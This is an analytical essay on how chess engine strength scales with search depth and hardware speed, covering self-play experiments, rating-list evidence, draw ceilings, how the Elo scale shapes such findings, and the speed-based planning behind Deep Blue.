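In Thompson's first experiment, Belle searching 5 plies scored 14.5 out of 20 against Belle searching 4 plies. That is 72.5%, equivalent to a rating advantage of 168 points. The standard error is √(0.725 × 0.275 / 20), or about 10 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for the score is 53% to 92%. In rating points, that is about +20 to +426. The same percentage score over 1,000 games would narrow the interval to between +145 and +193.

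Detecting a decline is harder still, because it means comparing two uncertain numbers. Suppose a ply is worth 200 rating points at one depth and only 100 at a greater depth. The deeper version should then score 15.2 out of 20 in the first match and 12.8 in the second. The difference is 2.4 points, but each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so 20-game matches could easily fail to reveal that the value of a ply had halved.

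Intuition is a poor guide to how many games a match needs. Arsenault, who had proposed Thompson's experiment on the newsgroup without knowing that Thompson had already run it, guessed that 16 games a match would give 95% confidence. Heinz told him it would take 500 to 1,000.

In *Self-Play Experiments Revisited*, Heinz (2000) reviewed the published results for chess, checkers and Othello and found that no experiment had demonstrated diminishing returns with confidence. He estimated that researchers would need 400 games per version to show that diminishing returns exist, and 1,000 to measure them. Some researchers had claimed a "chess anomaly", in which extra search brought diminishing returns in checkers and Othello but not in chess. Heinz found that the evidence supported the same conclusions in all three games.

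These experiments show neither that gains declined nor that they stayed constant. Zugzwang's average gain of 109 points per doubling had a 95% range of 76 to 143, and Heinz concluded that the result neither supported nor refuted diminishing returns. But seven experiments with different programs all found that deeper search helped a great deal on average, and chance is not a plausible explanation for that.

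### How often a deeper search changes the move

Playing thousands of long games took a lot of computer time in the 1980s and 1990s. In 1985 Newborn proposed a faster test, which searches each position in a set to depth 1, 2, 3 and so on, and records how often the preferred move changes. If an extra ply never changes the move, it can't make the program stronger. Newborn ran Belle to 11 plies on 447 positions, and the results closely matched those of Thompson's matches.

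In 1997 Hyatt and Newborn ran Hyatt's chess program Crafty to 14 plies on 347 positions. They expected the program's preferred move to change less and less often as the search deepened, but from 9 to 14 plies each extra ply still changed it in about 15% to 17% of positions. Heinz repeated the experiment with DarkThought, got the same result, and then extended it to 16 plies, where the rate was still around 15%. Between 30% and 50% of the new best moves had never been the program's first choice at any shallower depth.

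These "go deep" studies have the same problem as the matches, though less severely. With 347 positions, a rate of 16% has a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so a slow decline could easily look flat. Researchers repeated the experiment with Crafty in 2005, using a set of positions including 4,500 openings searched to 18 plies, and searched some positions to 20. They found that the chance of a new best move falls exponentially with depth, and falls faster for positions nearer the end of the game.

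A change of move also doesn't show how much better the new move is. In a quiet position, a program may switch between two equally good moves at every depth without becoming stronger. Guid and Bratko (2007) ran Crafty, Rybka and Shredder on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. The pattern of diminishing returns depended on how good the position was for one side, on the quality of the engine's evaluation function, and to some extent on the phase of the game and the material left on the board. If so, each chess program has its own curve of diminishing returns, which changes when its evaluation function improves.

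### Fritz at 5 to 12 plies

In December 1999 Heinz began the first self-play experiment with enough games to settle the question for at least one program. He used Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial engines of the time, whose makers added a self-play feature at his request. The search depths were nominal, with all of Fritz's pruning and extensions switched on. He played each opening twice, reversing colours for the second game. As a check, he also played 2,500 games between two identical 8-ply copies, in which White scored 51.4%.

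The main experiment consisted of seven matches between neighbouring search depths, with 14,650 games in total. An extra ply added 159 points at the first step and 169 at the second, but only 84 at the last. Heinz later extended every match to 3,000 games, which slightly changed some of the middle figures. *Self-Play* (Haworth, 2003) reports the extended results.

| Depths matched | Deeper side won | Drew | Lost | Points per ply |
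|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 v 5 | 56% | 31% | 13% | 159 |
| 7 v 6 | 55% | 36% | 10% | 169 |
| 8 v 7 | 49% | 40% | 11% | 137 |
| 9 v 8 | 48% | 41% | 11% | 134 |
| 10 v 9 | 42% | 48% | 10% | 115 |
| 11 v 10 | 37% | 51% | 12% | 92 |
| 12 v 11 | 35% | 53% | 12% | 84 |

Heinz could say with 95% confidence that the gains from 9 to 12 plies were smaller than those from 6 to 8. This was too cautious because, as Haworth pointed out, Heinz's method treated draws as half wins and half losses, which overstates the random variation, and ignored the independence of the matches. Correcting both problems raises confidence in the decline above 99.9% when comparing every second depth.

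The step from 6 to 7 plies is an exception, since the gain there was probably larger than the gain from 5 to 6. Haworth asked whether the value of an extra ply might rise at very shallow depths before it starts to fall.

At the later steps in the table, the deeper side won less often but did not lose more often, because more games were drawn. Excluding draws, it won 81% of games at the first step and 75% at the last. In rating terms, that is a fall from about 250 points to 193, or a little under a quarter, while the ordinary rating gain, which counts draws, fell by almost half. Much of the decline therefore comes from games in which neither side made a mistake large enough to lose.

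Other engines also gain less from each extra ply as search deepens. *Experiments*, a web page of short articles on computer chess, reports matches between copies of ProDeo, which it calls an old-fashioned engine, searching one ply apart. ProDeo gained 244 points from depth 4 to 5, 142 from 8 to 9, and 98 from 15 to 16. Its gains fell substantially within the range of depths where Belle and The Turk had seemed to show no decline, which makes it more likely that the early experiments missed a real one.

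Stockfish 9 (2018) fits Haworth's guess about shallow depths. Its gain per ply was only 23 points at depth 1, rose to 254 at depth 8, and then fell to around 30 by depth 25. The small early gains are probably a side effect of pruning. Stockfish prunes so many moves that a search of only a few plies examines very little, and the design helps only at greater depths. In matches at equal nominal depth, ProDeo scored 92% against Stockfish 8 at depth 4, 44% at depth 10 and 30% at depth 12.

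### From plies to doublings

These gains are per ply. If each extra ply multiplies the work by less than the previous one did, the gain per doubling of computation falls more slowly than the gain per ply, or doesn't fall at all.

Fritz's gain per doubling most likely fell with depth, though by less than its gain per ply. If its branching factor was about 3 at depth 6, the 159 points it gained from a ply there come to 100 points per doubling, the same as Belle's. The 84 points it gained from a ply at depth 12 would also come to 100 per doubling only if the branching factor had dropped below 1.8, a huge fall in six plies for a 1999 engine. If the factor stayed at 3, the last doubling was worth 53 points. The true figure is probably between 53 and 100.

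The calculation is possible for Stockfish 9 because *Useful data* lists how many nodes that version needed to reach each depth from the starting position. The next table combines those counts with the match results from *Experiments*.

| Depths | Points per ply | Branching factor | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 | 208 | 1.93 | 219 |
| 10 to 15 | 119 | 1.86 | 133 |
| 15 to 20 | 65 | 1.61 | 95 |
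| 20 to 25 | 35 | 1.35 | 81 |
| 25 to 30 | 28 | 1.48 | 49 |

Between the second row and the fourth, the value of a ply falls by 71% and the value of a doubling by 39%. So close to half of the apparent decline occurs because each extra ply takes fewer doublings, and the rest is a real drop in the value of a doubling. The numbers are rough, since each node count comes from one search and some of the deepest matches had only 100 games.

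*Experiments* also tested Stockfish 9 directly, by giving one side twice as much time.

| Time for 40 moves (slower side gets double) | Games | Points per doubling | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 1,000 | 109 | 55% |
| 30 seconds | 1,000 | 94 | 59% |
| 1 minute | 500 | 83 | 61% |
| 2 minutes | 500 | 66 | 63% |
| 5 minutes | 200 | 46 | 65% |
| 10 minutes | 100 | 52 | 61% |
| 20 minutes | 100 | 45 | 67% |

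The two methods agree fairly well. If the test machine searched one or two million positions a second, the shortest games correspond to a depth of about 15 and the longest to over 25, and the node counts imply similar gains at those depths. The gain seems to stop falling from 5 minutes onwards, but this may be chance, since the last result has a 95% range of roughly +7 to +85.

Adding up the gains from single doublings can overstate the total gain, as it does in the results on the same page. Going from 15 seconds to 30 added 109 points and going from 30 seconds to a minute added 94, for a total of 203, but the difference was 189 when the 15-second version played the one-minute version directly. Over three doublings, the sum is 286 and the direct result is 253.

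### Hippke's curve for Stockfish 8

Hippke's post *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) is the most extensive measurement of how a single chess engine's strength changes with computing power. Hippke started with Stockfish 8 at 17.5 million nodes per move, where a public rating list puts it at 3302. He halved the number of nodes twelve times, played each version against the next slower one, and subtracted the rating differences in turn from 3302 to rate the slower versions.

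| Nodes per move | Rating | Average gain per doubling over the range |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,300 | 1903 to 2802 | 225 |
| 68,300 to 1.1 million | 2802 to 3205 | 101 |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 3205 to 3302 | 24 |

Each row covers four doublings of computation. The gain from a single doubling varies a lot (one added 53 points and the one before it 175), but the overall trend is clearly downward, from very large gains at tiny budgets to very little at large ones.

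Other tests confirm the steep part of the curve. Hippke compared his results with an earlier experiment on another engine, Houdini 3, in which doubling from 2,000 to 4,000 nodes per move added 303 points. The gains then fell steadily, to 134 points from 256,000 to 512,000 nodes and 79 from 2 to 4 million. TechMate's gain of 156 points per doubling also fits, since a home computer of 1988 could search very few positions per move and was presumably low on the steep part.

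The flat part of the curve is much less certain. Hippke found a gain of 28 points for the doubling from 2.2 to 4.4 million nodes and 14 for the last doubling. But Houdini gained 79 points from about the same doubling as Hippke's 28, and Stockfish 9 gained 83 and 66 in games of one and two minutes. Stockfish also gained 218 points from eight times the thinking time, an average of 73 per doubling.

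Hippke's last match had only 100 games. Even if 70% of them were draws, a result of +14 is compatible with anything from −23 to +51. But four consecutive low results are unlikely to be bad luck alone. The sample command in the post also doesn't specify a set of openings. If every game started from the normal position, the engine would have played many similar, well-balanced games, most of them presumably draws, and the measured rating difference would have been too small.

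### Draws and the newest tests

In a much larger set of games, the apparent decline depended strongly on the choice of openings. The Stockfish developers matched version 17, released in 2024, with version 14, and then gave version 14 up to eight times as much time. This measured how much version 14 gained from each doubling against a fixed opponent instead of a copy of itself. They ran the test with ordinary three-move openings and again with openings chosen to favour one side.

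*Useful data* reports both ordinary Elo and a second scale based on pairs of games in which the engines play the same opening once with each colour. The second scale excludes tied pairs and compares the points won and lost in the rest. The two scales use different units, so only the trend within each column matters.

| Version 17's time for the game | Openings | Elo per doubling | Game-pair points per doubling |
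|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | One-sided | 61 | 67 |
| 10 seconds | Ordinary | 41 | 64 |
| 60 seconds | One-sided | 39 | 57 |
| 60 seconds | Ordinary | 21 | 52 |

Both sides also got a small increment per move. With ordinary openings, the Elo gain from doubling the time falls by half between the short games and the long ones, but on the game-pair scale it falls by less than a fifth. At the longest setting, 92% of the pairs ended level, which left little difference for Elo to measure. The engine with more time still did better in the remaining pairs, and in that sense strength was still rising.

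Heinz found the same pattern in Fritz. Each doubling helps less in winning tournament games, so returns do diminish in that sense. But the ratings don't show that deeper search has almost stopped finding better moves.

Newer versions also gain less from extra time than older ones. In very fast games with one-sided openings, a 20% advantage in time added 38 points to Stockfish 7 and 25 points to Stockfish 15, with errors of 4 to 7 points. Better software had already made the newer version over 600 points stronger, and extra computation adds less at that level. In this case speed and better software look more like substitutes.

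### Where on the scale the gains shrink

The rating at which gains shrink matters more to the dispute about hardware than the shape of the curve. In Hippke's data, each doubling still added around 100 points between 2800 and 3200, a range that starts at about the level of the best humans. If Houdini 3's full-speed rating was near 3200, as Hippke assumed, it gained 134 points at a rating of about 2800. The gains became small only at ratings that no human has reached.

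That favours the speed view over Berliner's. Deeper search did become less valuable, as he expected, but it still added plenty of strength at the level needed to beat Kasparov. Modern engines are imperfect evidence about the programs of the 1990s, though. At a rating of 2800, Stockfish 8 has a much better evaluation function than a 1990s program of the same strength and uses far less computing power. If Guid and Bratko are right that the evaluation function affects how much deeper search helps, the older program's strength might have levelled off sooner. The evidence from the period doesn't suggest that it did, but the experiments had too few games to rule it out.

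How much an extra ply adds at great depth is mostly guesswork. In a forum thread, Laskos fitted two formulas to noisy data on the gain per ply. In one, the gain falls towards zero, reaching about 30 points by ply 80, while in the other it levels off near 100 points. The two fitted almost equally well, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.91. He also predicted that the gain from doubling the time, then about 70 points, would fall to 50 by 2017. Tests of Stockfish 9 at 5 minutes and above found gains of 45 to 52 points.

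In the same thread, Blass argued in *Diminishing returns of increasing search depth* that a program could become practically unbeatable long before it could prove the result of the game. It would only have to find moves good enough to draw, and he suggested that searching 40 plies in the middlegame might be enough. Hyatt disagreed. He thought a program searching one ply deeper than its opponent would keep winning until the opponent could search to the end of the tree. He cited endgames with rooks and a single pawn as cases where depth decides the result.

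Laskos later more or less agreed with Blass. In another thread, *Doubling of time control*, he extrapolated results for the engine Komodo and estimated that doubling its time would add nothing at a rating of about 3700 to 3800, because every game against itself would end in a draw. The Stockfish tests suggest that this ceiling is partly due to the usual starting position. From openings that already favour one side, the stronger engine can still win, and extra time still raises its rating.

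## What a rating gain measures

Most of the gains reported so far come from matches between two copies of one program. But people bought faster machines to beat other programs and humans, and a gain against a copy may not fully carry over to those opponents. Nerici (2003) gave the usual reason in *SSDF figures suggest 35 Elo per doubling of speed*. The copy that searches deeper examines everything the other copy does and a little more. Both use the same evaluation function, so the shallower copy's errors are mostly ones that a slightly deeper search will expose. A different engine makes different errors, and it may correctly evaluate positions that the deeper copy misjudges at any depth it can reach.

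### Copies and rivals

Self-play can even get the sign of a change wrong. In the thread *Elo versus speed*, Vincent Diepeveen described adding a form of pruning to his engine Diep that let it search two plies deeper. The new version beat the old one, but the old one did much better against other engines, by about 20% in score. (He gave no match records.)

Self-play may understate the gain from added chess knowledge. In *Issue with self play testing*, CRoberson described teaching the engine Ares about one kind of attack on the king. The new version beat the old by 28 points. But the old version never launched such attacks, so the games didn't test whether the new one could defend against them, and CRoberson guessed that the true gain was perhaps twice as large. This and the previous example are only two anecdotes, but if they are typical, self-play overstates gains from speed and understates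 gains from knowledge, which would bias any comparison of the two in favour of hardware.

Peter Österlund, who wrote the engine Texel, ran a test that allows a direct comparison. He gave Stockfish, Crafty and Texel 6, 12 or 24 seconds for 60 moves and matched all nine combinations of engine and time limit against one another in 14,976 games. Averaging his results gives the following gains.

| Engine | Points per doubling against its own copies | Points per doubling against the other two engines |
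|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 156 | 159 |
| Crafty | 144 | 115 |
| Texel | 179 | 147 |
| Average | 160 | 140 |

Self-play overstated the gain by about a seventh on average, but it did not overstate Stockfish's gain at all. The margin of error was about 30 points for each pairing, so the figures for individual engines are rough, but the difference between the averages is probably real.

The overstatement also looks small at somewhat longer times. In the thread *Elo points gain from doubling time*, Komodo 5 played only against Houdini 3 and gained 107, 93 and 81 points from three successive doublings, starting at half a second per move. Stockfish 9 gained 109, 94 and 83 against itself at similar speeds. The engines and machines differ, so the close agreement is partly luck.

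Results may differ for very deep searches. In De Billoëz's thread *Real engine ELO* (2026), John Kominek reported a 648-game match between two copies of Stockfish 11, one searching 268 million nodes per move and the other twice as many. The copy searching more nodes won by 45 rating points, give or take 13. When Kominek rated the same two copies in one list with many other opponents, they were only 15 points apart. The gap between Stockfish 11 and Stockfish 10 also shrank in the combined list, from 39 points to 27.5. The measured gain from doubling the nodes therefore fell by two thirds, while the gain from the software improvement fell by less than a third. This comparison covers only one doubling, at a depth few people ever use.

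### Old programs on new machines

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) rated programs for decades by playing them against one another at about three minutes per move. It often tested the same program on older and newer machines, mostly against other programs, so its list is some of the best evidence of the rating gain from faster hardware outside self-play.

In 2008 the association moved to machines with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. Ratings rose by 120 points on average (Grace 2013, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*). Grace used results from another rating list to estimate that the 64-bit system added about 30 points and each doubling of cores added 30 to 60, which leaves 0 to 30 for the doubled speed. But extra cores always waste some work, so doubling the speed should add at least as much as doubling the cores. These estimates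 are consistent only if each doubling, of speed or of cores, added about 30 points.

Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on Komodo, divided the gain differently in Picado's thread *When PC double speed how do we calculate the Elo Gained?* (2021). His rule was that four threads are about as good as one thread running three times as fast. He attributed 70 points to the threads and 44 to the doubled clock speed, for a total of 114. The seven engines he checked had gained 112.

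The full list, in Sandin and Haworth's *The SSDF rating list, 2020-07, in memoriam Tony Hedlund* (2020), goes back to the early 1990s. These averages come from matching programs by name across machines.

| Change of machine | Programs | Average gain | Estimated speedup | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium 90 MHz to Pentium 200 MHz | 5 | 79 | 2.2 | 69 |
| Pentium 200 MHz to K6-2 450 MHz | 5 | 69 | 2.25 | 59 |
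| K6-2 450 MHz to Athlon 1.2 GHz | 13 | 90 | 2.7 | 64 |
| Athlon 1.2 GHz to four-core Q6600 2.4 GHz | 13 | 114 | 6 | 44 |
| Q6600 to eight-core 1800X 3.6 GHz | 12 | 45 | 2.7 | 32 |

The speedups in the first three rows are ratios of clock speeds. The fourth also uses Kaufman's rule for threads, and the fifth assumes that eight cores are 1.8 times as fast as four. Newer processors generally do more work per clock cycle, so the real speedups were probably larger, and the gains per doubling smaller, than those in the table. Several pairs in the fourth row also compare a program's single-processor edition with its multiprocessor edition.

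In the 1990s, doubling hardware speed added at most 60 to 70 rating points on the Swedish list, while self-play experiments with Belle and Zugzwang had shown gains of about 80 to 110. Self-play may not explain the whole difference. Uri Blass pointed out in *Elo versus speed* that programs on the Swedish list used their own large opening books, which leaves fewer moves for extra speed to improve.

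Forum estimates cover about the same range. The 35 points in the title of Nerici's thread came from the Swedish list. Kappler (2000), in *Is double the computer speed adds approximately 30 FIDE rating points?*, answered that everything he had seen pointed to 70, though he expected the gain to taper off. A reply in Steve B's thread *Increase in Elo ..Question For The Experts* gave 60 to 70. Kaufman's figure for fast games was 63.

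### Human opponents

Nobody seems to have measured how many rating points a doubling of hardware speed gains against humans. Telling a 70-point gain from no gain would take roughly 150 games at each of two speeds, but Regan counts only a few hundred notable games between humans and computers under tournament conditions in forty years, with a dozen at most for any major version of a program. Nerici guessed that the gain against humans would be even smaller than on the Swedish list, because engines resemble one another more than they resemble people.

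The Swedish association's corrections are indirect evidence for that guess. The association wanted its ratings to match the human scale but kept finding them too high. According to the history Kominek quotes, it lowered the list by about 180 points in several steps between 1985 and 1989. It took off another 100 in August 2000, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* page. Grace found that the list's leader gained about 50 points a year over this period, or about 550 from 1989 to 2000. If the list was right in 1989, games between computers had exaggerated that progress by around a fifth. But the association may instead have set the level too high in 1989.

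Because there were so few games, Regan rated the moves instead of the results. He used the engine Rybka 3 to analyse the moves from matches between humans and computers, and converted the size of the errors into a rating. He found that the ratings people had estimated for early computers were basically right. For a single event, though, the margin of error was often 200 points or more, far too wide to show the effect of one doubling of hardware speed.

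### The draw ceiling

Draws limit how large a rating gap can get. Regan considers an engine that can draw some share of its games against any opponent, even a perfect one. Suppose the engine is rated 3600 and can always draw half its games. At worst it loses the other half, so it scores 25%. Under the Elo formula, a 25% score corresponds to a deficit of 191 points, so no opponent, however fast its hardware, can earn a rating above 3791 by playing this engine.

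| Share of games the engine can always draw | Its lowest possible score | Largest possible lead over it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 512 |
| 20% | 10% | 382 |
| 50% | 25% | 191 |
| 80% | 40% | 70 |
| 90% | 45% | 35 |

An engine that draws 90% of its games against a perfect player and loses the rest is rated 35 points below perfect play, about half of what doubling the hardware speed is supposed to add. Regan notes that the engine might have to choose slightly inferior moves at random, so that opponents can't prepare for its weaknesses. He thinks the rating ceiling may be close in chess and higher in Go, where games are longer and a tiny difference can decide them.

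Even a much weaker engine can score some points through draws. Peter Berger complained in De Billoëz's thread that the newest engines, playing long games from the normal starting position, never get through ten games against Crafty without conceding a draw. He thought such draws should almost never happen. The rating gap on the Swedish list already reflects them. Crafty 25 is 531 points below Stockfish 11 (on an older machine), which predicts a 4.5% score for Crafty, and one draw in ten games is 5%.

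Kominek built rating ladders for several versions of Stockfish. The versions played in a shared tournament at up to 262,000 nodes per move, and above that each version played only slower and faster copies of itself. Stockfish 10 and 11 passed 4000 with no sign of levelling off, while versions 12 to 15.1, which evaluate positions with a neural network, levelled off near 3600. Kominek says that Stockfish 15.1 would still easily beat Stockfish 10 if both searched the same number of nodes. From some openings, slower copies of the newer versions could draw a certain share of games against faster copies, which limited the faster copies' rating gains. Stockfish 10 kept making mistakes that a faster Stockfish 10 could exploit. A version can therefore gain less from each doubling of nodes because its slower copies play better.

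The starting position can affect a measured rating gap about as much as the engines do. Kominek compared the ten strongest engine settings in his data with twelve that were about 160 points weaker, from each of 324 starting positions with shuffled pieces. The gap between the groups was 245 points from one position and 84, about a third as much, from another. The normal starting position was the third worst at separating the two groups.

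Equal rating gaps can also come from different patterns of results. A program that wins 10 games in 100 and draws the rest scores 55%, as does one that wins 55 and loses 45, so both lead their opponents by 35 rating points.

### Elo as a logarithm

Even without these problems, the choice of scale would affect how strength appears to grow with computing power. Linear gains in Elo points need exponentially more computing power, as people often say of chess strength in general, but the Elo scale is itself a logarithm of the odds, the ratio of points won to points lost. If each doubling of computing power adds the same number of Elo points, the odds grow as a power of computing power.

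A regression on the history of chess programs gives 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, so the odds grow as computing power raised to the exponent 242/400, or about 0.6. Ten times the computing power multiplies the odds by 4, and a hundred times multiplies them by 16. Doubling the odds takes a little over three times the computing power. Ratings rise linearly as computing power grows exponentially, but when expressed as odds, the same results look like a fairly ordinary case of diminishing returns.

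*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examines how the choice of performance measure affects whether the performance gap between AI developers with large and small budgets closes. It assumes that both developers' computing power grows exponentially, but at different rates. If the measure has an upper limit, the gap always closes eventually, because both developers end up near the limit. If it has no limit, then under mild conditions the gap closes only when performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. A rating that gains a fixed number of points per doubling of computing power grows as the logarithm, so the gap widens forever.

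Chess illustrates both cases. Suppose two engines start level with a human champion. One engine's computing power doubles every year, the other's quadruples, and each doubling adds 70 rating points.

| Years | Rating gap between the engines | Slower-growing engine's score against the human | Faster-growing engine's score against the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 60% | 69% |
| 3 | 210 | 77% | 92% |
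| 5 | 350 | 88% | 98% |
| 10 | 700 | 98.3% | 99.97% |

The gap between the engines keeps growing when they play each other, but the difference in their results against the human peaks after a few years and then almost vanishes. Fogelson and colleagues point out that cheap smartphones can now beat world champions, so a bigger machine no longer helps for that purpose.

They add that playing strength may be unbounded only in some games, depending on whether draws are possible. In chess, the rating gap would also eventually stop growing because of Regan's ceiling. They also cite experiments on smaller games in which ratings measured against perfect play levelled off as programs searched longer. So Elo measured against other engines keeps rising after win rates against humans have saturated, but it probably won't rise forever.

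The power law also depends on adding up many small rating differences. In *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model*, Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues (2015) compared such sums with directly measured gaps between the strongest and weakest programs for several board games. The two should be equal under Elo's model, but they weren't. They concluded that the model describes large gaps poorly, and suggested a curve for the expected score with a floor above zero and a ceiling below 100%. Guaranteed draws would produce that shape. The exponent of 0.6 is therefore more reliable for a tenfold difference in computing power than for a millionfold one.

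### What survives a change of scale

Whether returns to faster hardware diminish depends on the scale. Grace argues that, in general, progress that slows on one measure speeds up on some other. If each doubling of hardware speed adds 70 Elo points, returns are constant in Elo. Returns accelerate when measured as odds against a fixed opponent, because each doubling multiplies those odds by about 1.5. They shrink to nothing when measured as percentage score against a human champion, because the score approaches 100%.

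The shares of progress attributed to hardware and software also depend on the scale. Suppose faster hardware and better software each add 300 Elo points. Measured in Elo, each accounts for half the gain. Measured by percentage score against an opponent of the program's original strength, the first improvement raises the score from 50% to 85% and the second raises it only to 97%, so whichever comes first accounts for about three quarters of the gain.

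The choice of Elo, odds or percentages doesn't change which player is stronger or whether two players are evenly matched. It therefore doesn't affect how much faster an old program must run to match a new one, or how fast a program must be to match the world champion. Raw match scores don't depend on the scale either. When one copy of Stockfish has twice as much time as another, it scores a smaller share of the points at longer time controls, although draws complicate the explanation.

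The case for speed requires only that enough doublings would have carried a program past the human champion. But the number of doublings needed depends heavily on how much self-play exaggerates the gain from each one. A program 400 points short of the champion needs a machine 23 times as fast if each doubling adds 88 points, as in Belle's second experiment. At 60 points per doubling it needs one 100 times as fast, and at 35 points nearly 2,800 times. If speed doubles every two years, these speedups take 9, 13 and 23 years.

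## Deep Blue and the bet on faster chips

In October 1989 Kasparov beat a chess machine called Deep Thought in both games of an exhibition match in New York. Its builders estimated how far its rating was below his, converted that gap into search speed, and spent most of the next eight years building a machine that fast. That machine, Deep Blue, beat him in 1997. The team had planned on the relation between speed and strength and got the result it wanted, but it had also rebuilt the machine's chess knowledge along the way, and by the end it no longer treated speed as its main problem. The win is therefore less clear support for the speed view than it seems.

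### A student's chip

In June 1985 Feng-hsiung Hsu, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, concluded that a whole chess move generator would fit on one chip. Hitech, Berliner's machine at the same university, used 64 chips, one for each square of the board. Hsu refined the design of Belle's move generator, worked on the chip for six months and waited another four for the first working copies. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) reports that the chip generated up to two million moves a second, ten times as many as Hitech's 64 chips.

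Thomas Anantharaman, a fellow student, had written a toy chess program. With Hsu's chip generating the moves, it searched 50,000 positions a second. The two decided to enter the North American computer championship, which was seven weeks away. Hsu had no time to build castling or the repetition rule into the hardware, so a workstation searched the early plies under the full rules and the chip hardware searched the rest. The machine, ChipTest, contained at most $1,000 worth of parts and scored half the possible points.

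A year later ChipTest gave the team its first big success, winning every game at the 1987 championship. It searched 400,000 to 500,000 positions a second, while Cray Blitz, the reigning world computer champion, searched 100,000. ChipTest also used a new method, singular extensions, which searches deeper wherever a position has only one good reply. Hsu devised it after noticing that programs entered lines of forced moves when neither side had searched far enough to know the outcome.

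Deep Thought followed in 1988 with two processors and better evaluation hardware. The team tuned the machine's roughly 120 evaluation parameters automatically, by comparing the moves it chose with those played in 900 master games. That November, Deep Thought became the first computer to beat a grandmaster in a tournament game when it defeated Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title. By the summer of 1990 it had scored 50% in ten tournament games against grandmasters.

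| Machine | Positions per second | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Toy program with Hsu's chip, 1986 | 50,000 | – |
| ChipTest, 1987 | 400,000 to 500,000 | Won the North American computer championship |
| Deep Thought, 1988 | 750,000 | Beat a grandmaster |
| Deep Thought with six processors, 1989 | Over 2 million | Lost 2–0 to Kasparov |
| Deep Thought 2, 1991–95 | 3 to 5 million | Reached about 200 points below Kasparov |
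| Deep Blue, 1996 | About 100 million | Lost 4–2 to Kasparov |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | About 200 million | Beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5 |

From 1988 to 1997 the speed rose about 270-fold, or nearly one doubling a year. If ordinary hardware doubled in speed every two years, it would have become about 23 times faster over the same period. The remaining factor of 12 came from better chess chips and running hundreds of them together.

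### Two forecasts from 1990

Hsu and three of his colleagues published their forecast in 1990, when most of the team had moved to IBM. They planned a machine with 1,000 new chips that would search a billion positions a second, enough to look 14 or 15 plies ahead in most positions. If each extra ply adds 200 points and multiplies the work by six, a thousandfold speedup adds 3.9 plies, or about 770 points. They expected a rating of about 3400, which was 800 above Deep Thought and 500 above the highest rating Kasparov had reached.

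They thought speed alone would be enough only for "a serious challenge", and that other planned improvements would then let the machine win, perhaps as soon as 1992. Kasparov conceded that a machine searching a billion positions a second might defeat most grandmasters, and added, "But not Karpov and me!" He thought the very best players could prepare for a machine's particular weaknesses.

Berliner's group published the opposite forecast the same year, after its self-play experiments with Hitech. As Regan quotes it, the group warned that such projections had repeatedly overestimated the actual gain. It concluded that deeper search without more knowledge would not produce world championship chess "in any foreseeable time". Murray Campbell, who worked on Deep Thought's evaluation function, co-wrote both papers.

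Thompson's experiments had suggested that Belle's gains in playing strength tapered off as it searched deeper. *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) replied that faster machines had not shown this tapering. Hitech and especially Deep Thought played well above the level that Belle's results predicted for their speeds.

They weren't sure why, but offered three guesses. Belle's design may not have suited higher speeds, the later machines searched more selectively, and deep searches may need different chess knowledge in the evaluation function. If any of these is right, the later machines stayed on the line partly because their designers had changed the program. A chart that joins Belle, Hitech and Deep Thought therefore doesn't measure the effect of speed alone, although Hsu's team used one to plan its next machine.

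### The planning sum

The 1995 paper sets out the calculation. Deep Thought was about 350 points below Kasparov. He had also studied all its games, and the team guessed that this preparation might be worth another 200 points, for a total of 550. At 200 points per ply, the machine needed three more plies, each costing a factor of six. Deep Thought searched about 700,000 positions a second, so equality with Kasparov required at least

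700,000 × 6³ ≈ 150 million positions a second.

(The version that lost in New York could search over two million, but Deep Thought had earned its rating mostly at the lower speed.)

IBM also used a simpler rule, that each tenfold increase in speed adds 200 rating points, or 60 per doubling. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) quotes it from a 1995 paper by C. J. Tan, who worked on the project at IBM. This rule gives smaller gains than 200 points per ply, which at a branching factor of six comes to 257 points per tenfold increase and 77 per doubling.

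| Speed (positions per second) | Gain over Deep Thought at 200 points per ply | Gain at 200 points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 195 | 151 |
| 150 million | 599 | 466 |
| 200 million | 631 | 491 |
| 1 billion | 811 | 631 |

The two rules give different answers about whether the plan was good enough. At 200 points per ply, 150 million positions a second covers the 550-point gap with a little to spare. At 200 points per tenfold increase in speed, the machine would need nearly 400 million, and the 200 million that Deep Blue reached would leave it about 60 points short of a well-prepared Kasparov. The 200-point allowance for preparation was a guess, and it matters just as much as the choice of rule, because under the tenfold rule it requires ten times the speed.

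Deep Thought 2 provided a partial test of the rule. It searched 3 to 5 million positions a second, four to seven times as many as its predecessor, and the gap to Kasparov shrank by about 150 points, from 350 to about 200. This is within the 126 to 171 points that the rule predicts for that increase in speed. But Deep Thought 2 also had more chess knowledge in its processors and completely new software. Either those changes added almost nothing, or the extra speed added less than the rule predicts.

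Experience with this machine also changed the team's plan. They concluded that they had to build the missing long-range chess knowledge explicitly into the hardware, and that deeper searches should be more selective. These conclusions were much closer to Berliner's position than the 1990 forecast was.

### A chess program in silicon

Hsu's original chip only generated moves. Its successor took more than three years to design and was a complete chess machine, with a move generator, an evaluation function and a controller for the alpha-beta search. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes the revised version that played in 1997.

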